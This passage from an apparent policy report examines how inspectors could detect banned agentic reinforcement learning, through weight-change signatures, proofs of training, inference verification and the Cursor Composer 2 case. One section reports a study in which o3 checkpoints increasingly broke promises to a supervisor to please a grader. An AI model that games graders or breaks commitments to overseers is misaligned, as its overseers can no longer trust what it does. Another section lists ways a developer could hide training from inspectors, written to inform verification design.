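| Repeated filtering and fine-tuning | The model's own output | 69.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | The model's own output | 68.5% |

A high share of unchanged weights suggests that the model learned from text to which it already assigned high probability. Repeated filtering and reinforcement learning both produce this pattern, so the measure suits a rule that covers both. But ordinary preference training also produces it, and such a rule would presumably allow that.

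Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, instead measured how far the model's outputs had moved. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. Their preferred measure takes the base model's responses to prompts from the new task and calculates how much less probable, on average, the trained model makes them. The drift that developers commonly log is the reverse, calculated on the trained model's responses. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had produced less drift, and the model had forgotten less of what it could do before. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of attempts the model already makes, so it tends to find a solution close to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning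 can pull the model toward a distant one.

But low drift doesn't prove that the developer used reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model showed the same balance between new and old skills. So if the invented developer ran its hidden stage on a copy and then distilled the copy into the released model, the released model might drift as little as if it had gone through that stage directly.

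### Which directions change

A third approach looks at the structure of each weight matrix, the table of numbers that one part of the model multiplies its input by. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the principal directions, and they account for most of the matrix's effect.

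Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning barely rotates these directions and leaves the sizes $\sigma_i$ almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changes both considerably more. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, so the difference doesn't simply reflect how much each model learned.

They also found that reinforcement learning changes the weights most important to the principal directions less often than chance, and small weights more often. The finding about small weights is weaker evidence of a distinct way of learning, because the format developers use to store weights makes small ones easier to change.

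### The dispute over number precision

Training programs commonly keep a precise 32-bit copy of each weight and round it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, for the model's calculations. Bfloat16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts at one of these values must move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so this would take about 20 steps in the same direction.

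To test whether rounding explained the unchanged weights, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32 bits. The models performed just as well, but the unchanged weights were gone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger, and most of the effect disappeared. They also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by up to 0.00001, however small the weight was. With a stricter test equivalent to exact equality, they still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in twelve models trained by reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% in three trained by supervised fine-tuning.

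The gap between the methods therefore remains when the changes are counted better, but researchers disagree about its cause. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues think that training does tend to change certain weights, and that rounding only makes this more visible. They point out that the training program adds up changes in 32 bits, so rounding alone can't explain why some weights never change.

Work from 2026 gives rounding a larger role. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from three families on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. Developers keep weight updates small because larger ones make reinforcement learning unstable. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, where only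 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32 bits also changed in bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) combines the explanations: reinforcement learning makes small updates, the model's structure steers them away from the principal directions, and rounding hides many of the changes.

These three papers are mainly about sending new weights efficiently between computers, so they compare models a few steps apart. An inspector would compare the start and end of a whole stage, over which many small changes can add up. Still, the experiments with precision and learning rate show that the share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the size of the steps. Supervised fine-tuning in very small steps might look like reinforcement learning. A developer could also remove this sign by training in 32 bits, apparently without making the model worse.

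A related claim has held up less well. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the changes, though few, were almost "full-rank", meaning that they pointed in nearly as many independent directions as possible. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that such a count can barely distinguish training from random noise. By one common count, supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen model changed its weights in 97% of the possible directions, compared with 99.6% for random noise. A measure that gives more weight to the largest directions scored the same change 4.5 times lower than noise. Inspectors comparing training methods should use a measure of that kind.

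### Agents leave the same pattern

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues applied their tests to six models trained as agents on tasks such as web research, software repair and online shopping, and to two trained on human preferences. The principal directions again rotated only slightly, and the changes again avoided the weights most important to those directions. An inspector using these tests couldn't distinguish a web agent from a model trained on single-turn mathematics or from a chat model trained on human preferences.

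The similarity isn't surprising, since both kinds of training use the same policy gradient. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues were also looking for a common pattern, and a study designed to find differences might find some. It would have to train many copies of one base model on single-turn or multi-step tasks, with the same compute and step size, and then test whether a classifier could tell which kind of task new copies were trained on.

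A model's behaviour may help distinguish between kinds of training. The multi-turn study by Zhu, Jin and colleagues also measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task that a model solves with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a base model that succeeds only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving the task at least once in 100 attempts. In earlier work on single-turn tasks, reinforcement learning didn't enable models to solve tasks beyond those the base model could solve with enough attempts. In this study, the model trained on multi-turn tasks stayed ahead of its base as $k$ increased. However, imitating a stronger agent could plausibly have the same effect.

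### Identifying the base, the subject and the teacher

Weights are better evidence of which base model a model was trained from. Reinforcement learning often leaves more than half of the stored values identical to the base model's, an overlap that would never occur by chance between two independently trained models. Heavy supervised fine-tuning can leave under 1% identical, in which case an inspector would have to check how closely the two sets of values are correlated.

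Even the locations of the changed weights seem to reveal more about the base model than about the training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same base, using different data and algorithms. In one layer, the weights changed in two of the models typically shared 55% to 60% of their combined positions, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. This overlap helps to show that a developer started from a particular model, but not how the developer then trained it.

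An inspector can use model diffing to learn what the training covered. This means running the base and trained models on the same text and comparing their activations. If the activations differ most consistently on command-line output, the training probably included a lot of it. That would be a useful lead, but training a model to imitate an agent's trajectories could produce the same difference as reinforcement learning in the agent's environment.

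Distillation is harder to detect from weights because the student usually starts from a different base than the teacher. An inspector could instead check whether the student assigns unusually high probability to the teacher's trajectories, compared with similar ones from other agents. But the developer could reply that its web crawl picked up the teacher's public transcripts.

### A series of checkpoints

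With checkpoints from throughout training, an inspector can examine each stage separately. Cryptographic fingerprints are enough to show that the weights changed after the last declared stage, and comparing the weights themselves also shows how much they changed.

The rate at which weights change can also help to check a developer's account of training. In the experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky, models up to 8 steps apart had more than 98% of their stored weights in common. If a developer using similar settings says that two checkpoints are 8 steps apart but a fifth of the weights differ, some steps are probably missing from that account. This check works best early in a stage. In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then levelled off at around 80%.

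Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints to study reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They took four checkpoints from OpenAI's reinforcement learning of o3, before any safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of each one on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a certain feature $f$ and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The difference between the two copies is the measure:

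$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy's output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using two sets with opposed authorities rules out the simpler explanation that the model uses the grader's preference to infer what the user would like.

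In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Gaps on neutral coding style choices also grew on average over 14 tests, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones. When neither authority was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

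Apollo Research's overview of its work, *A Science of Scheming*, summarises the finding as "production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking". This is a little too general for a study of one training run at one company. The study is still good evidence, because the trend appears within a single run and Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints learn more from the documents.

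The grader gap would not work as a test for banned training. The study doesn't separate the effects of multi-step and single-turn tasks, and a large gap can arise without reinforcement learning. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a version of gpt-oss-120b to please graders, and it had a gap of 81 points against the user on one coding feature. Even the unmodified model averaged a gap of 33 points on that feature.

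An inspector could get enough compute to use the method, though. The study fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, using about 20 million tokens per copy. Doing the same for four checkpoints of the invented developer's model would take about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 1,200 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, plus the compute for running the tests. Access is the bigger obstacle, because the inspector must be able to fine-tune the checkpoints. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training, when the developer still has them all.

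### How a developer could hide the trace

The easiest way to hide a stage of reinforcement learning is to combine it with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning leaves 10% of the weights unchanged, reinforcement learning leaves 80% unchanged, and the two affect weights independently. An inspector who had only the pre-trained base and the released model would then find 8% of the weights unchanged, which is well within the range for fine-tuning alone. The order of the stages doesn't affect this figure.

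Merging hides the trace in a similar way. If a developer averages the weights of an agent and a fine-tuned chat model that share a base, the merged model differs from the base almost everywhere, because the chat model does. Averaging also halves each change from the agent's training. An inspector can't look for a standard "agent direction" either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging, describes separate runs of reinforcement learning on the same task as changing the model in unrelated directions.

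The developer can also refuse to provide the base model, or provide the wrong one. If the invented developer presented a checkpoint from after its hidden stage as the base, every later comparison would match its declaration. The inspector would need proof that the checkpoint existed before the hidden stage began, such as a cryptographic fingerprint the developer had filed before then.

A developer could also spoil a weight-by-weight comparison by rearranging a finished model's weights. To test their theory, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues reordered and rotated parts of a model in ways that don't affect its output, and the overlap with changes in an ordinary run fell to the level of chance. An inspector could try to reverse the rearrangement, and would at least have reason to ask why the developer had made it.

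### How reliable an accusation would have to be

Suppose a share $q$ of inspected developers have broken the rule, and a test flags a fraction $d$ of the violators and a fraction $f$ of the innocent. The probability that a flagged developer is guilty is

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)f}$$

If 5% of developers cheat and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others, only 32% of the flagged developers actually cheated. For 95% of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.25%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would have to test about 1,200 models from developers known not to have cheated and get no false alarms. *The Path Not Taken* compares 6 agents with 12 other models trained by reinforcement learning, and finds no difference that a test could use.

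Even a test that is right about a third of the time may be reliable enough to justify asking for logs or checkpoints, since an innocent developer would lose little by providing them.

Researchers could measure the error rate with blind trials. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a blind trial for a different question. Claude receives the weights of two small models and must identify which one the researchers trained to agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Claude may analyse the weights but not run either model. A trial for inspectors could use the same design, with one model trained on single-turn tasks and the other on multi-step tasks. It should also include models that were later fine-tuned or merged, because a developer with something to hide would probably do both.

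## Cryptographic and recomputation proofs of training

An inspector can learn little from finished weights about how a developer made them, but the developer can keep records during training that let the inspector check the procedure later. These records are a proof of training if a verifier can use them to confirm that specific data and a specific procedure produced the weights. Researchers have built such proofs for small models, and a 2026 design would extend them to the largest pre-training runs. Nobody appears to have built one for agentic reinforcement learning. The methods could still help enforce a ban, because a developer may find it easier to prove that its reinforcement learning used no tools than to prove what happened in a run that used them.

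### Hashes, commitments and reruns

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint that an inspector can use to compare checkpoints. The same file always gives the same hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer gives an inspector the hash of its training data in January, the developer can't swap the data in June without the inspector noticing. A hash used this way is called a commitment because it binds the developer to the data without revealing the data.

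A Merkle tree lets the inspector check one document without receiving the rest. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To show that a document belongs to the committed set, the developer reveals the document and one neighbouring hash per level of the tree. For the invented developer's 10 billion pre-training documents, the proof needs 34 hashes, which take up about a kilobyte.

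A developer can commit to invented records, so the inspector has to rerun some of the training. The inspector loads one checkpoint, runs the committed code on the committed batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The inspector must choose which segment to rerun after the developer has committed to everything, or the developer could produce genuine records only for the segments it expects to be checked.

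Suppose the invented developer's declared single-turn reinforcement learning stage had 1,000 weight updates, 50 of which differed from the declaration. An inspector who reran 59 updates chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 50. The reruns would take roughly 6% of the stage's compute, or 7,300 chip-hours.

Honest reruns often fail to match exactly, because chips round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between chip models. The inspector has to tolerate some mismatch or require the developer to use a fixed order.

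### Early proofs, 2021 to 2024

Jia and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning* partly to let developers prove that they owned a model. The developer saves regular checkpoints, along with the batches and settings used between them. The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts results within a set distance of the saved ones, to allow for rounding differences. Other researchers later forged proofs that passed this check with less work than honest training. This undermined two assumptions behind the scheme, that forgery would take at least as much work as training and that nobody could exploit the allowance for rounding.

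Shavit (2023) adapted the idea for arms-control-style agreements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would have to show inspectors which training run produced those weights and that the run followed the rules. The snapshots are harder to fake than a developer's own checkpoints because the chip makes them. Inspectors would also have to track the supply of chips, since they couldn't check a chip they didn't know about.

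*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on verifying the data. In its scheme, the developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which leaves the developer less freedom to construct a forgery. The scheme also relies on the fact that a model temporarily predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably didn't use them. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the forgeries then known from work on proof-of-learning.

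Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the mismatch in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded numbers close to a rounding boundary. A verifier with a different type of chip follows the recorded choices and gets exactly the same weights. The researchers demonstrated this on an image model and on GPT-2, a language model nearly a thousand times smaller than the invented developer's.

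### A design for the largest pre-training runs

A rerun normally requires the developer to hand over data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing its private inputs. The main obstacle has been cost. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that this overhead comes from how existing systems work. Those systems convert a model's arithmetic into a form that suits the proof, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. They are also far too slow for a whole training run. The paper proposes a design that would check the chips' actual arithmetic, but only at random points.

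Before training, the developer publishes a commitment:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $R$ is a Merkle root, $W_0$ is the initial weights, and $\|$ means joining strings end to end. The specification describes one complete training step, including the model's structure, the method for updating weights and the order of additions. The specification stays private, and the inspector receives only its hash.

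During training, the developer's chips compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these roots as commitments. Devices on the cables between servers separately hash the traffic. Without this outside record, a developer could publish a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

The inspector can then choose a step, an intermediate result and some random entries in it. The developer reruns that part and proves that the entries follow from the committed weights and data. If the entries crossed a cable, the developer also proves that they match the recorded traffic. The steps form a chain because each one starts with the updated weights from the previous step.

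A developer can also commit to claims about the whole run, such as a cap on total operations, a limit on the share of data that a public classifier flags, or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase. Each later proof would also check these claims. For claims about phases, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the structure of the private specification.

The commitment to the data also supports a claim of no reinforcement learning. If the developer fixed every training example before the first step, the model can't have trained on attempts it generated during the run. But this doesn't rule out imitation, since the committed data could include another agent's trajectories.

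Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million:

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the order of calculations | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimised software |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate of 81 terabytes |
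| Proving the sampled calculations | About 0.33% | Estimate for one mix of checks |
| Total | About 2–10% | Sum of the above |

### Why 4,605 samples can be enough

The proofs are affordable because they check only a sample of the entries in each large table of numbers. As in the search for hidden trajectories, $k$ random draws miss a fraction $f$ of wrong entries with probability $(1-f)^k$. Keeping this below a target $\tau$ requires

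$$k \geq \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{-\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{f}$$

For $\tau = 10^{-20}$, the numerator is 46.05, and dividing by $f = 0.01$ gives 4,605 draws. The exact formula gives 4,583, so the approximation slightly overstates the number needed. With 4,605 draws, the chance of missing a 1% deviation is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-21}$.

This guarantee weakens quickly when fewer entries are wrong. If 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the same 4,605 draws miss them all about 1% of the time. One layer's output in the Llama example has about 34 million entries, and the draws would miss a single wrong one more than 99.9% of the time.

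The guarantee also assumes that the inspector has chosen the right table in the right step. If 1% of the steps in a run are false, checking 500 random steps in full has a 0.7% chance of missing every false one. Each full check takes about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000, so 500 would cost about $7 million. The mix of checks in the cost estimate would cost about $326,000 because it includes 10,000 checks of single operations but only 10 of full steps.

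Extra data is easier to find. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it committed to, $Q$ random checks of the inputs detect this with probability

$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability. If the invented developer had mixed the 320 billion tokens from its hidden stage into pre-training, $\alpha$ would be 1.032 and the inspector would need about 147 checks. The method wouldn't detect the hidden stage if the developer ran it after the committed run ended.

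### How far the design is from working

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They measured the overhead of fixing the order of calculations, but the proof system exists only as a design. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass for a language model in the number formats that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this proof the riskiest part of their plan, and their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If the proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

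The design covers only dense models, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use a different part of their weights for each token. The devices on the cables also can't observe traffic between chips in the same server. This gap matters little for a stage as large as the invented developer's, which would take more than four years on a single 8-chip server.

Hardware faults are harder to deal with. Chips occasionally make silent errors, and at the rates assumed in the design, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have roughly 100 to 1,000 of them. An inspector who found one couldn't tell from that error alone whether the developer had tampered with the run, so a dishonest developer could blame a deliberate change on the hardware.

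The estimate of 2–10% probably doesn't apply to agentic training either. The slowdown from fixing the order of calculations rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192. Most of this slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which becomes 23% to 82% slower. Attention accounts for nearly half of the operations in the invented developer's 100,000-token attempts, so as a rough estimate, fixing the order could make the weight updates about 25% slower.

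### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so before training starts the developer can commit only to the process that produces the rollouts, not to the rollouts themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat this as an open problem and list several things the commitment would need, including sampling seeds, reward rules and a check on the limits that PPO places on each update. Their list doesn't cover delayed updates or tools.

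| Feature of the training | What the developer would have to record | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The seed and sampling settings for each rollout | The verifier's chips must reproduce the same choices |
| Rollouts from the current weights | The checkpoint that generated each rollout | The developer must keep or recreate many checkpoints |
| Delayed updates | The checkpoint behind each part of a rollout | Several versions of the weights may contribute to one attempt |
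| Reward | The scoring program, or the reward model with its own proof | A program with a time limit may give a different score on a slower machine |
| Tools and websites | Every response the model received | The same request may bring a different response later |

Delayed updates are common because waiting for the slowest rollout leaves chips idle. When an unfinished rollout resumes in a later round, as in the *AgentMath* system, the weights have changed. A verifier who used a single checkpoint for the whole rollout would get a mismatch even if the developer was honest.

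Tool use is the hardest part of agentic training to verify. A verifier can restart a container and repeat the model's commands, though some programs give results that depend on the date or on timing. Nobody can make a search engine repeat last month's results. The developer could store each response and have the verifier treat it as given, but the proof would then show only how the model reacted to the stored text, which the developer could have invented.

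Simulated tools, like those in *SWE-World*, would be easier to verify because a developer could also commit to the simulating models and their seeds. In principle, a verifier could then reproduce both the agent's actions and the simulated results.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code problems that a fixed rule can score, because these need no reward model. Training on such problems is often single-turn, so a ban on agentic reinforcement learning would probably not cover it.

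### Checking rollouts from strangers

Developers have already had to check rollouts in decentralised training, where outside contributors supply some of the computing. In 2025, Prime Intellect used such contributors to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. The company needed a way to detect whether a contributor was secretly running a smaller model to save money.

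It used a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) designed for checking inference, which means running a trained model. The contributor sends a compact summary of the model's activations along with the text. The verifier runs the text through the correct model and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

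Matching activations don't prove that the large model wrote the text, because a contributor could write it with a small model and then run it through the large one to produce the summary. So Prime Intellect also checked whether the tokens were plausible choices for the large model and whether the attempts had ended properly. A formula determined which problems each contributor should attempt, and the company rejected rewards outside the permitted range.

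INTELLECT-2's checks protected Prime Intellect from its contributors, whereas an inspector needs protection from the company that runs the training. The checks covered the rollouts but didn't prove that Prime Intellect used those rollouts correctly to update the weights. They also didn't have to handle tool responses.

Prime Intellect's later projects did little to fill these gaps. For SYNTHETIC-2, the company checked reasoning examples from outside contributors, but the project produced a dataset rather than a trained model. INTELLECT-3's training included agentic tasks, but it ran on a single cluster of 512 chips, so the company had no outside contributors' rollouts to check.

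### Proving that training was single-turn

Under a ban on agentic reinforcement learning, the developer needs to prove only that its reinforcement learning was of a permitted kind. It could commit to every prompt before the reinforcement learning stage began. The developer would then prove, for each rollout the inspector selects, that the committed checkpoint and seed produced every token after the prompt.

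If both checks pass, the rollout is very unlikely to contain a tool's output. Output inserted after the model's words wouldn't match the tokens the model would have generated, and a new prompt containing the output wouldn't appear in the committed list. The checks would also catch a multi-step run stored as separate single-turn examples. The inspector wouldn't need to replay any website.

No published work seems to have tested this combination, and it has weaknesses. If the check tolerates small differences, as *TOPLOC* does, a developer might be able to insert a very short observation, such as a single digit that the model could plausibly have written. A model could also write both sides of an imagined exchange with a tool in one long response. This would pass the check because no tool was involved, but it might still teach the model some of an agent's habits.

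### What a valid proof doesn't rule out

An unbroken chain of proofs from the initial weights to the released weights would rule out the invented developer's hidden fourth stage. If the developer trained the model further after the last committed step, the hash of the released weights would no longer match the committed hash. This is a much stronger check than comparing job records, but it works only if the proofs cover every stage, including reinforcement learning.

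An inspector also needs to check where the initial weights $W_0$ came from. The first proof in the 2026 design shows only that the developer correctly carried out a training step from $W_0$. A developer could commit to the weights of an existing agent and call them the initial weights. An inspector could prevent this by requiring the developer to generate $W_0$ from a public random seed.

Even a complete chain doesn't show whether the procedure produces an agent. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a model was trained on a particular dataset. Such a proof could be valid for a dataset full of trajectories, so somebody would still have to decide what the dataset may contain. Limiting the share of data that a classifier flags may not help much, because Yang and colleagues trained a fairly capable software agent on 500 trajectories, which would be 0.05% of the invented developer's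 fine-tuning examples.

A proof of one training run does not show that no other run took place. A developer could prove the history of a harmless model, train a second copy as an agent on other chips, and sell access to that copy. Records of the cluster's total computing might reveal the extra work if both runs used the same cluster.

Proofs of inference would make this substitution harder. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Together with a proof of training, such proofs could show that customers were using the model whose history the inspector had checked. They wouldn't cover an agent that the company used only internally, unless the inspector also required proofs for that use.

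### Whether to verify inference first

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into verifying training now. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international effort to slow the development of the most capable AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as part of a broader package of policies from their organisation, the AI Futures Project. According to *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), the proposal recommends verifying inference first and training later.

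Under inference-only verification, developers could use monitored chips to run permitted models but not to train new ones. This check is necessary because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of possible verification methods points out. *If you can't trust then verify* describes one approach, in which one computer hashes all the output files and another reruns a small sample in a secure environment to see whether the hashes match.

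Starting with proofs of inference would help during a pause on training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field, argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools could let them reopen. David says he isn't an expert, but the point is sound. Inference is also simpler to prove than training because it has no backward pass or weight updates. *NANOZK*, for example, uses a separate proof for each layer of the model.

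Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but she doesn't dismiss it or argue for going straight to training verification. She describes verifying training as arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

Her distinction matters for a rule that permits tools and bans agents. Halting all training would prevent new agentic reinforcement learning, but it would also stop developers from training the tools the rule allows. Verifying inference could therefore serve as a temporary measure, but it can't replace a check on training.

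It would still disrupt agentic reinforcement learning on monitored chips. Generating rollouts is a form of inference, so an inspector who checked only that responses came from a permitted model would have no reason to object to the first batch. After one weight update, however, the developer would need to generate rollouts with new weights, which aren't on the permitted list. The developer could still filter the first batch and fine-tune on it using other chips, though a single round of filtering might achieve little, as in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

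The standard of proof would have to be high. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three thresholds and concludes that a scheme would have to meet at least one to slow training substantially:

- Proof of work or of memory use accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Rerunning outputs leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity available for smuggling out hidden data.

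According to the essay, no known prototype had reached any of these targets. The 95% threshold might also be too lenient for a ban on agentic reinforcement learning. Over a year, the unexplained 5% of the hypothetical developer's chip time would be enough to run the hidden stage more than five times.

Special hardware could make some of this checking unnecessary. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, discuss a proposal to make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train models for about ten years. These chips would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. A developer could generate rollouts on them, but would need other chips to train a model on the results. Like inference-only verification, the proposal would stop the training of tools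 as well as agents.

A government that wants the training of tools to continue therefore has good reason to support both kinds of research now. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept for dense pre-training alone to take about three years, and a ban on agentic reinforcement learning mainly concerns the stages after pre-training.

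## Training that is split between firms, outsourced or given another name

A proof of training covers only the runs a company chooses to prove, and a declaration covers only the work the company counts as its own training. Agent training often falls partly outside both for ordinary commercial reasons. One company may turn another's model into a coding agent, hire a supplier to run part of the training, or train on its customers' sessions and call this product improvement. Even if every company's declaration is true, an inspector who reads only one can miss the agentic reinforcement learning.

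### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

Anysphere, also known as Cursor, makes Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2, a coding agent. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave prices and test scores and credited the improvement to Cursor's first run of continued pre-training, which prepared the model for reinforcement learning. The post didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

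VentureBeat reported that a user discovered the base model within hours by intercepting the program's traffic and reading the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the base model, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. These accounts suggest that the launch post was incomplete, but not that it was false about the training. The discovery was partly luck, because the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception.

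Cursor mentioned reinforcement learning, so an inspector would have known to ask about it. But if Cursor had stopped after continued pre-training, its own declaration would have contained no reinforcement learning, even though Moonshot had already used it to train Kimi K2.5 to work with tools and direct sub-agents. Moonshot's declaration, in turn, can't cover what Cursor did later.

Cursor says about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's. That is nine times the EU's indicative threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as its provider. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. This time Cursor named Kimi K2.5 on its product page.

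Two companies can also train one model together. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 as the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* covers the chips and the data filtering, but not which company did the reinforcement learning. In June, SpaceX had announced that it would buy Anysphere, Cursor's developer. A merger puts both companies' records under one owner, which makes them easier to request but less independent of each other.

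### When a supplier generates the attempts

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains which company did each part of the reinforcement learning. Cursor updated the weights and ran the coding environments on the same platform that runs its customers' cloud agents. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains models for other companies, ran the model that generated the attempts.

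In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that Cursor made all the weight updates in one cluster but generated rollouts in smaller clusters around the world. When customer demand was low, it also generated rollouts on chips that normally served Composer 1.5.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume pessimistically that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Composer 2's training supports the assumption for generation, but Cassano says the weight updates still needed a single cluster.

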